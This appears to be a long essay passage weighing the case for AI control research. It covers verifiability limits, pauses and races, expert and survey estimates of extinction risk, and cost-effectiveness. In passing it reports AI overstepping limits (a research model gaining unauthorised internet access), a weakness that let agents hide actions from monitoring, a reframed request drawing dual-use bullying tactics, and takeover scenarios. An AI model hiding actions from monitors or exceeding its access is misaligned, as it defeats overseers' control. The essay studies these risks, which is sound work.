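Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the methods engineers use to prove things about restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, would work for a superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, which rules out those methods. They also admit that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war, but they don't think it obvious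 that the same practical confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence.

### Building something that people can check

The main reply is that nobody needs to check every possible program. Engineers can write one particular program so that its behaviour is easy to prove. For example:

```
n = 10
while n > 0:
    n = n - 1
```

The number *n* starts at 10 and falls by 1 on each pass, so the loop stops after ten passes. The same programming language can also express programs where nobody can tell whether they will stop.

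A small change to the loop makes the question much harder. Suppose the loop halves *n* when it is even, replaces it with 3*n* + 1 when it is odd, and stops when *n* reaches 1. The loop has stopped for every starting number anyone has tried, but no one has proved that it always will. An engineer who needs a guarantee that a program will stop should avoid loops like this one.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI. They would start with parts that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. An ordinary neural network already has the property of stopping, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. To make its outputs acceptable as well, they add a judge, a program that replaces any output it rejects with a safe default.

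Suppose that a neural network recommends insulin doses, and a final step reduces any dose above 10 units to 10. The system will then never give more than 10 units at a time, however strangely the network behaves. But 10 units may still be dangerous for a patient who hasn't eaten. The safety rule is therefore open to Russell's King Midas problem, because the system can follow it exactly and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Melo and colleagues accept that writing the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

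The reply is also weaker for AI agents that write and run code. When an agent's output is a program, the judge has to predict what that program will do, so the halting problem applies again. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) makes this argument about current agents, which connect a fixed language model to a general-purpose computer. It shows that no algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a known dangerous one.

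Real computers have limited memory and time, so the question can be answered in principle. But Franco and Gershenson show that under these limits it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Every known method can take impossibly long in the worst cases. Trying every input of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, would take about 10⁹⁰ tests, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

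The worst cases may be rare, and developers could require agents to write only code that a checker can verify quickly. That would make the agents less useful, though nobody knows by how much. If they became much less useful, companies would have a strong reason to drop the requirement.

Self-improvement causes a further difficulty. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that people can check a fixed system at one moment, but that no algorithm can certify in general that a safety property will still hold after the system next changes itself. If people insisted on checking each new version before it ran, AI could improve only as fast as they could check it, and only in ways that left it checkable.

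### How much safety is enough

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, objects that AI safety research assumes the control problem has a solution, although nobody has shown that it does. He considers the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100 per cent safe. He thinks anything less is not enough when human survival is at stake.

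He also distinguishes several kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car obeys literally, even in the middle of a motorway. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the passenger, who may be safer but is no longer in charge. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes two kinds in between, in which the machine applies common sense to an order or works out the intention behind it. Under either, people give up some direct command in exchange for the machine's better judgement, which seems reasonable if its goals are good.

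The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy is more cautious than some titles in this field. It lists the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions" and without full rigour. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results like Turing's rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, which is much weaker than saying control is impossible.

Research on control can be very valuable even if it cannot guarantee safety. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to 63 per cent over a century, while an annual chance of one in 10,000 adds up to only 1 per cent. Reducing the risk from the first level to the second would be most of what such research could achieve.

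Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that there can be no general guarantee that a complex AI system will keep to a given target in all the conditions it may meet in open-ended use. He argues from worst cases because, in his view, a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult situations too. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, so the title's claim that alignment is not solvable refers only to a general and permanent solution.

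He adds that human values conflict, change over time and may change because of AI, so they aren't one fixed target. Even systems that each meet their target can do harm together. For example, one agent might be allowed only to read customers' records and another only to send messages. Each is safe alone, but they can leak the records if they can talk to each other. Franco and Gershenson prove a similar point about agents in groups. Melo and colleagues' method works for properties that a combined system keeps when all its parts have them, such as stopping, but safety often isn't one of these.

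In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) report a result about misuse. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said that a coworker might be trying to make them unhappy and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics that a bully could use just as well.

They model this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither can always work out the best strategy unaided, but the AI can. Three things can't all be true:

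- The AI always tells the defender enough to find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to find his.
- The AI can't tell the two apart, so both receive the same advice.

The proof assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, finding his own is a much easier calculation, so any advice that is always enough for her will also always be enough for him.

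The obvious solution is to give up the third condition by vetting users, as some companies already do for their newest models. Selective advice can also help. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that reveals everything leaves the defender's expected score at a half, while one that reveals only the facts that favour her raises it to three-quarters. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the AI is on the defender's side, so their theorem can't show whether people could control a superintelligence that wasn't on their side.

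### From research to restraint

If control were impossible, research on it could not reduce the danger, and nobody would lose anything by postponing it. In the test *q* × *p* × *H* > *S*, *p* would be zero, so control would not be a pressing research problem. People could protect themselves only by never building superintelligence, since a five-year pause would delay the harm by just five years. Finding out whether control is possible would still be worthwhile, because a convincing proof that it is impossible would be a strong argument for a ban.

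More likely, control is possible but will come late. In the earlier example, with a median of 16 years until superintelligence and ten years of research to do, the chance that control comes too late is 35 per cent. Suppose governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for five years, and the yearly chance of someone building it is then the same as before. If research continues during the ban, the chance of being too late falls to 19 per cent. If research stops as well, the chance stays at 35 per cent, because researchers will still have ten years of work to do when the ban ends. So unless control is impossible, restraint and research each make the other more valuable.

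Yudkowsky has long thought it more likely that the control problem has a solution nobody will find in time than that it has none. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he warned against calling the problem unsolvable, because that is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this into a case for stopping. They argue that because nobody designs the goals of modern AI, a superintelligence made by present methods would almost certainly have goals its makers hadn't chosen, and achieving them would kill people as a side effect. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but their methods have to work the first time on a system that could defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty that puts large concentrations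 of AI chips under supervision, with governments ready to use force against violators.

Their near-certainty is hard to justify because it requires much stronger versions of premise 3 and of instrumental convergence than the evidence supports. But the case for restraint, like the case for research, doesn't depend on it. Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, put the claim more modestly on the American public affairs channel TVW, saying that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if people built it with current methods and understanding.

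In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, signed it. CBS News reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 announced plans for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

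The statement would still allow most uses of AI, which makes it easier to support than a complete stop. It is also harder to enforce, because a company trying to train a better programmer might end up with a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. Scientists are unlikely to reach the agreement that the statement requires without a lot of research on control, so it is partly a call for that research.

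MIRI says that AI development should stop until someone solves alignment. Großmann objects to making everything depend on a solution, because if nobody can solve alignment once and for all, development would stop forever. He would rather spend money now on making institutions more resilient and on watching for harm after companies release their systems.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of training new models there and at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of his statement, in which he explains why people build something they believe could kill everyone. He writes that many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in the stakes, while those at Anthropic have but think they must build it first because nobody else will act responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies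 but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Hubinger agreed with him publicly and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He considered the risk from present models low and thinks most of them are fairly well aligned, but he is worried about superintelligence that comes from AI improving itself.

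Hinton said 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The report also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction soon.

Paul Christiano's warning is notable because he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and had always been more moderate than Yudkowsky. Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) reports that he saw a 10 or 20% chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people, and roughly even odds of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes him as saying that there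 was "a meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, went further in three lectures that November. Speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast as they could. He favored slowing down now, until companies and governments had the security and risk management to stop later, when it would matter most.

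Christiano's estimate of the risk from AI built in a hurry is close to the even odds he gave in 2023 for the period after human-level AI. The biggest change is in when he expects the danger. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people* reports that he thought AI might fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. So his new urgency comes mostly from premise 4, and it would weaken if progress slowed.

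These people know the systems unusually well, and Coxon gave up his job. But they have worked in the same few organisations and read the same arguments, so their four warnings are not independent evidence.

### Pacing and the pauses

In September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, the essay argued that AI was advancing faster than safety measures, that companies needed stronger testing and independent evaluators, and that companies and countries each needed to coordinate among themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also praised the essay. Amazon did not support an industry-wide slowdown.

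Amodei wants companies to slow down together. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. According to the Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), its reason was that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. In July, Amodei and more than 1,000 other people in the industry asked the American government to support a coordinated slowdown.

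An example shows how these positions are compatible. Suppose that a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if the careful one does and 40 per cent if the careless one does. The overall risk is 30 per cent. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 40 per cent. If both pause until research has halved both risks, it falls to 15 per cent.

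But Anthropic's argument depends on its being safer than its rivals, and every company in a race has a reason to believe that about itself. If the careful company's system were just as dangerous as its rival's, dropping out would leave the risk at 40 per cent, and the remaining company might even take more time because it had no competitor.

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, but for much shorter periods than most of these proposals call for. It halted training of its latest models for two weeks during the summer, according to The Korea Times. It stopped again in September, after a research model got internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred.

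The second pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and the internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is about a tenth of the 3.6 months METR's time horizon has recently taken to double. OpenAI used the time to find and repair weaknesses in its security, which was worth doing, but it didn't wait for a solution to alignment. The pause does show that a leading company can stop at short notice when it wants to, even with rivals close behind.

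### The case against slowing down

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. He called the warnings irresponsible and not grounded in science, and wanted governments to rely on existing laws (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

Huang has a point that the estimates lack scientific support. Neither Hubinger's 10 per cent nor Christiano's 50 per cent comes from a model with a record of successful predictions. They are personal judgements, and Marcus judges differently. But Huang's zero is also a judgement, and a much bolder one, because nobody can show that the risk is zero without being able to calculate it. His remark is also about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang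 himself had said in August that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

He also questions the companies' motives. He told CBS News that those asking for a slowdown were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", which Financial Express takes to mean liability for harm their products cause. That is a good reason to read any proposed agreement carefully, but a slowdown could leave liability unchanged. Nvidia, which sells the chips that train these models, has a financial interest too, and none of these motives settles whether the danger is real.

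LeCun told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because people will get most of their information through AI. A treaty that let only a few supervised organisations work on advanced AI could increase that danger. This drawback is smaller if the restrictions cover everyone, including governments, and apply only to the most capable systems.

President Donald Trump's main reason for not slowing down is competition. TVW reports that he stresses beating China, has signed orders to limit regulation by the states, and prefers a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release. If China kept developing AI while America paused, the pause might only change which country built superintelligence first.

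The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. A country six months ahead can pause for almost six months without falling behind, but it can't pause alone for five years. The argument also assumes that the winner will control what it builds. If neither country can control a superintelligence, both lose whichever one builds it, so they have a common interest in an agreement. They may still race if each believes that it could control a superintelligence and the other couldn't.

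Christiano thinks poor security makes the problem worse. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his fear that if a company built a very powerful AI but delayed using it for safety reasons, someone would steal the system or the methods behind it. The company would lose its lead during the pause. But thieves can also steal what companies build while racing, so people on both sides of this argument have reason to want better security first.

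The last objection is that research on control needs stronger models to study. Huang made a similar argument in January, saying that frightening investors away would hold back work that makes AI safer, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang has a problem with "AI will end the world" narratives*. The history of the field supports a stronger version of the argument. If the world had paused AI for ten years in 2016, researchers would have spent the decade studying game-playing programs because they would have had no language models.

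That is a good argument against pausing too early or for too long, but researchers could still study existing models during a pause. They are far from finished with those, as the partial success of Anthropic's work on flattery shows. Bostrom proposed developing AI quickly and pausing just before its full use, when there is most to learn. The deaths he counts against delay are a further reason to keep any pause short.

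A late pause works only if developers recognize when to begin it. The Straits Times reports that METR and the non-profit Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

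## How control research ranks against other problems

Premise 6 is that control research is worth more than anything else the same people and money could achieve. It concerns *S* in the test for a pressing problem, *q* × *p* × *H* > *S*.

### What AI researchers think of the work

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about one part of this comparison. Respondents read a summary of Russell's King Midas problem, in which an AI follows a request literally and misses its purpose. They then said whether the problem was important, and how it compared with other problems in AI in difficulty and in the value of working on it today.

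In 2016, 352 AI researchers, about a fifth of those invited, answered a survey that included questions about controlling AI smarter than humans. Of those who answered these questions, 39 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But 63 per cent thought work on it today was less or much less valuable than other AI work, and about 8 per cent thought it was more valuable.

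*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which was sent to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. This time 41 per cent called the problem very important and another 13 per cent placed it among the most important in the field. Compared with other AI problems, 36 per cent thought it harder and another 21 per cent much harder. Even so, respondents did not generally think that work on it today was more valuable than work on other problems. The paper charts the answers to that question but gives no percentages.

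These answers can be consistent, partly because of timing. The same respondents expected human-level machines around the middle of the century. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession was 10 per cent two years after the arrival of such machines and 60 per cent thirty years after it. Someone with those views could think the problem enormously important and still expect most of the useful work to happen in the 2040s.

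The problem's difficulty may also have lowered its rating. If one problem is ten times as important as another but a year's work on it makes only a tenth as much progress, a year spent on either is equally valuable. Most respondents had also chosen to work on other problems, so they had reasons to think well of them.

A result from the same survey that is harder to reconcile is that 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than at present, up from 49 per cent in 2016. People who want to move resources into a field usually think an extra researcher would do more good there. But the survey defined safety research as anything aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, and its examples included policy research and making algorithms easier to interpret. Respondents may have wanted more of this without wanting more people on Russell's problem. They may also have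 thought the extra resources should come from outside AI, while the question about Russell's problem compared it only with other AI research.

The 2023 answers are therefore some evidence against moving AI researchers from other problems to this one. They are much weaker evidence against training new people for it or funding it with money that would otherwise be spent outside AI. They also come from a time when AI agents could do very little alone.

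### Estimates of the danger

AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, that 2,052 (about 10 per cent) replied, and that 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

The table combines Portfolio's figures for 2024 with earlier figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, and "extinction" includes similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

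| Chance of extinction from | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 15.7% | 5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances | 2024 | 18.3% | 10% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 14.4% | 5% |

The median for the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few answers change. In 2023, 47 per cent of those who got the general question gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. In 2024, 51 per cent did so across all three versions, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

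The answers about control are also too high to be consistent with the answers about extinction from AI in general. Extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than all kinds combined. Yet the group asked about control gave the higher average in both 2022 and 2023. People commonly make this mistake because a specific story often seems more likely than a general description that includes it. The averages show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but they can't support fine comparisons with other dangers.

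AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the results by pointing out that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. That is good evidence of what respondents believe, but their beliefs could still be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI experts have no track record of predicting general AI, so nobody can check how reliable their probabilities are. Superforecasters, who have such a record in other fields, put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent in a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, while AI experts put it at 3 per cent.

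People who fear AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely and offering $50 for taking part. Only about 10 per cent of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so people committed to the worry can't have been a large share of the sample. But 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot or a great deal about these effects gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

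Unlike these surveys, a Delphi study lets experts see one another's views and reconsider their answers over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts from around the world. One of the risks they considered was AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. In the paper's summary of comments, one expert expected leading models to finish engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours alone by 2030, which could make sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure possible. On METR's measure, AI reached the lower end of that range in 2026, although it still fails at about half of tasks that long. Several experts doubted that the more pragmatic countermeasures would be enough, and one thought they would reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount".

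In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts also judged who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Responsibility covered an actor's obligation to lead, ability to help and part in causing the harm. The experts spread it across many actors, including AI developers and governments.

Unlike the question about Russell's problem, a ranking of risks does not compare the value of working on them. Another researcher may do more good working on a moderate risk that everyone ignores than on a severe one that thousands of capable people already work on.

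### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, have a standard way to include this. They compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. For an extra researcher, the three combine as follows:

good done per extra person = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share solved / growth of the field) × (growth of the field / extra person).

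The three factors for ranking problems are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because one more person makes a field of 100 grow by 1 per cent but a field of 10,000 by only 0.01 per cent. Multiplying the three factors gives the good one more person would do.

Control research is still a small field. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 per cent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, which it defined broadly. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, a tiny fraction of what companies spend on making AI more capable.

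These figures are rough, and headcounts are becoming a worse measure as AI does more of the research. Anthropic had nine copies of Claude do 800 hours of work on weak-to-strong generalization for about $18,000. If such work is useful, the field is less neglected than it looks from the number of people in it. But companies can also use AI labour to make AI more capable, and they have more reason to use it for that.

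Suppose, for example, that doubling a field of 1,100 people for ten years would remove 1 per cent of the risk that AI kills everyone, and that each further doubling would remove as much again. One extra person working for those ten years would then remove about 0.0013 per cent of the risk. If the risk is 10 per cent, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, that person would save nearly 11,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

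Suppose the researcher costs $200,000 a year, or $2 million over the ten years. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for very roughly $5,000, so the same money given to them would save about 400 people from diseases such as malaria. On these assumptions, control research is worth about 27 times as much as those donations. It would still be the better choice if a doubling removed only 1/2,700 of the risk.

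But if the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the researcher saves about 410 lives, and the two choices are practically equal. If the risk is 10 per cent but 100,000 people already work in the field, the researcher saves about 120 lives, and the malaria charities are clearly better. The 1 per cent is invented, and nobody has measured anything like it. Optimism about either the risk or what research can do could therefore reverse the result, and so could a crowded field.

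The comparison also depends on who is choosing. A machine-learning researcher whose alternative is making advertisements slightly more effective gives up little by moving to control, so *S* is small, while an epidemiologist who would have to spend years learning AI gives up a great deal. Premise 6 is therefore much easier to defend as a case for adding some people and money to the field than as advice to everyone, and it becomes harder to defend as the field grows.

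### Whether the future distracts from the present

AI already helps people produce fake videos and can reproduce prejudices in decisions about jobs or loans. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms and makes them harder to regulate. That summer Jan Brauner, one of Grace's co-authors, and Alan Chan replied in *Time* that people could discuss both.

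Researchers can test part of the editorial's claim. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then asked them how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

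AI researchers also seem able to worry about both. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 71 per cent thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. When Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by how many respondents felt extreme concern, the first six were about misinformation, manipulation, authoritarian control, inequality, dangerous groups and bias. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh. The survey took place only months after hundreds of scientists and executives publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

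But neither result rules out competition for money and time. Worry can grow without limit, while a legislature has a fixed number of sitting days and a university a fixed number of posts. If a research council moved a tenth of its AI budget from discrimination to superintelligence, research on discrimination would lose that money even if the public remained just as worried about it. A headline also has a much weaker effect than years of news coverage.

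Funding control research takes money from work on AI's present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone to that work. If it would have gone to making AI more capable, both kinds of safety research could grow together. About 2 per cent of AI papers are on safety of any kind, so there is plenty of other AI research to take money from.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

*Nature* also argued that talk of extinction suits technology companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors and customers. Strict safety rules could also keep out smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Huang's complaint about companies that want to escape liability reflects a similar suspicion.

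Some of the people who warn about AI raise their own conflict of interest. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced it. Palisade found the speakers through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews can't show what most employees think.

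Coxon, who had just quit his job, insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press. If he is right, public statements understate what people inside the companies believe, which would be odd if the companies were trying to sell their products through fear.

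The surveys are better evidence, because most respondents have nothing to gain from the marketing of a few companies. In 2023 the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent among both academics and people in industry. According to Portfolio, the latest survey probably under-represented staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. So the worry is common among researchers who don't work for the companies that would profit from it.

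In 2023, 55 per cent of those respondents thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Many of them evidently thought that the public worries for the wrong reasons but still has something to worry about.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund research on AI safety, paid for the survey. Their interest in the subject is a reason to check the work, and Grace and colleagues made that easier by registering their analysis in advance and publishing the anonymised data. Researchers who study control also have an interest, because their careers depend on other people believing in the problem. That is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the problem less likely to exist.

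A company can benefit from talking about control without doing much of the work, as the fate of OpenAI's 20 per cent computing pledge suggests. If companies announce more research than they fund, the field is more neglected than it looks and an extra researcher outside those companies is worth more, so the self-interest objection supports premise 6 in one respect.

### Whether alignment work speeds up AI

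The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks alignment work may do harm even when people do it sincerely. In *ASI existential risk: Reconsidering Alignment as a Goal* (2025), he argues that making AI do what its users want also makes it more useful and easier to sell, which brings in money for more powerful systems. For example, Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for safety, and companies used it to turn language models into popular chatbots.

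Some control research that looks specialised would also have commercial uses. A completely successful method of weak-to-strong generalization would help people control a superintelligence, but it would also let companies build better products from poor training labels.

In the earlier example of a race between control and superintelligence, a project might shorten the ten years of research by one year but also bring forward the median arrival of superintelligence. The example shows how much acceleration would cancel the benefit.

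| Median arrival | Research still needed | Chance that control comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 10 years | 35% |
| 16 years | 9 years | 32% |
| 15 years | 9 years | 34% |
| 14 years | 9 years | 36% |

A project that saves a year of control research makes people safer as long as it brings superintelligence forward by less than about 1.6 years. Most projects in a field of 1,100 people would save less than a year of research and could hardly speed up a much richer industry by 1.6 years, so they should be judged by the ratio of the two effects. Much of the commercial benefit would also have come anyway, because companies that want obedient products have strong reasons to invent ways to make them.

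A control project ranks lowest against other problems when it improves products but adds little to control. A project that companies would not have funded, such as a test for hidden goals, is more likely to rank above them. AI Impacts' definition of safety research excludes any safety that comes simply from making AI more capable, and researchers could use a similar rule to choose projects.

Nielsen also argues, more generally, that the main danger may be the knowledge a superintelligence gives people, such as instructions for weapons that a small group could use to kill billions. An AI that faithfully served its users would give such knowledge to malicious ones too. This is a good objection to treating alignment as the whole of AI safety, and it resembles the danger of a tyrant with an obedient machine. But an AI that ignored its makers couldn't be relied on to keep the instructions secret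 either. Control would therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a safe superintelligence, and some money should go to defences against misuse, such as better vaccines and stronger limits on who can use the most capable systems.

AI researchers' views on the pace of AI progress may also be changing. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 39 per cent a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't measure a trend. But anyone who agrees with that majority should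 count acceleration as a serious drawback of alignment work and value projects that cause little of it.

### Research that helps with present systems too

Some research, such as work on finding the reasons for an AI system's choices, reduces the harm that AI does now and also prepares for superintelligence. Someone whose bank uses AI to refuse her a loan would like to know the reasons, and people who supervise a superintelligence would need to know its reasons to tell whether it is helping them or only appears to be. In the 2023 survey, 61 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

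Work on deception, on monitoring agents and on securing the computers they run on has similar double uses. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a real company in 2026, and better monitoring might have limited it. If *B* is the present benefit of such research, the test for whether to do it now becomes

*q* × *p* × *H* + *B* > *S*.

If *B* is large enough, the research is worth doing even if superintelligence never arrives. This also weakens the distraction objection, because the same researcher is working on both problems.

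Companies will pay for much of this double-use research themselves, since customers dislike assistants that lie or delete their files. A charity or government that funds an extra researcher may therefore add less than the total benefit of the work, because a company would have hired someone to do it a year later.

Research on problems that present systems barely have, such as supervising AI whose work nobody can judge or detecting a goal that a system has good reason to hide, is the least likely to find a commercial sponsor. It has the smallest *B* and depends most on *q* and *p*, so people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon will rate it lowest. But if superintelligence might come within twenty years, this is also where one more researcher is likely to make the most difference, because so few people work on these problems.
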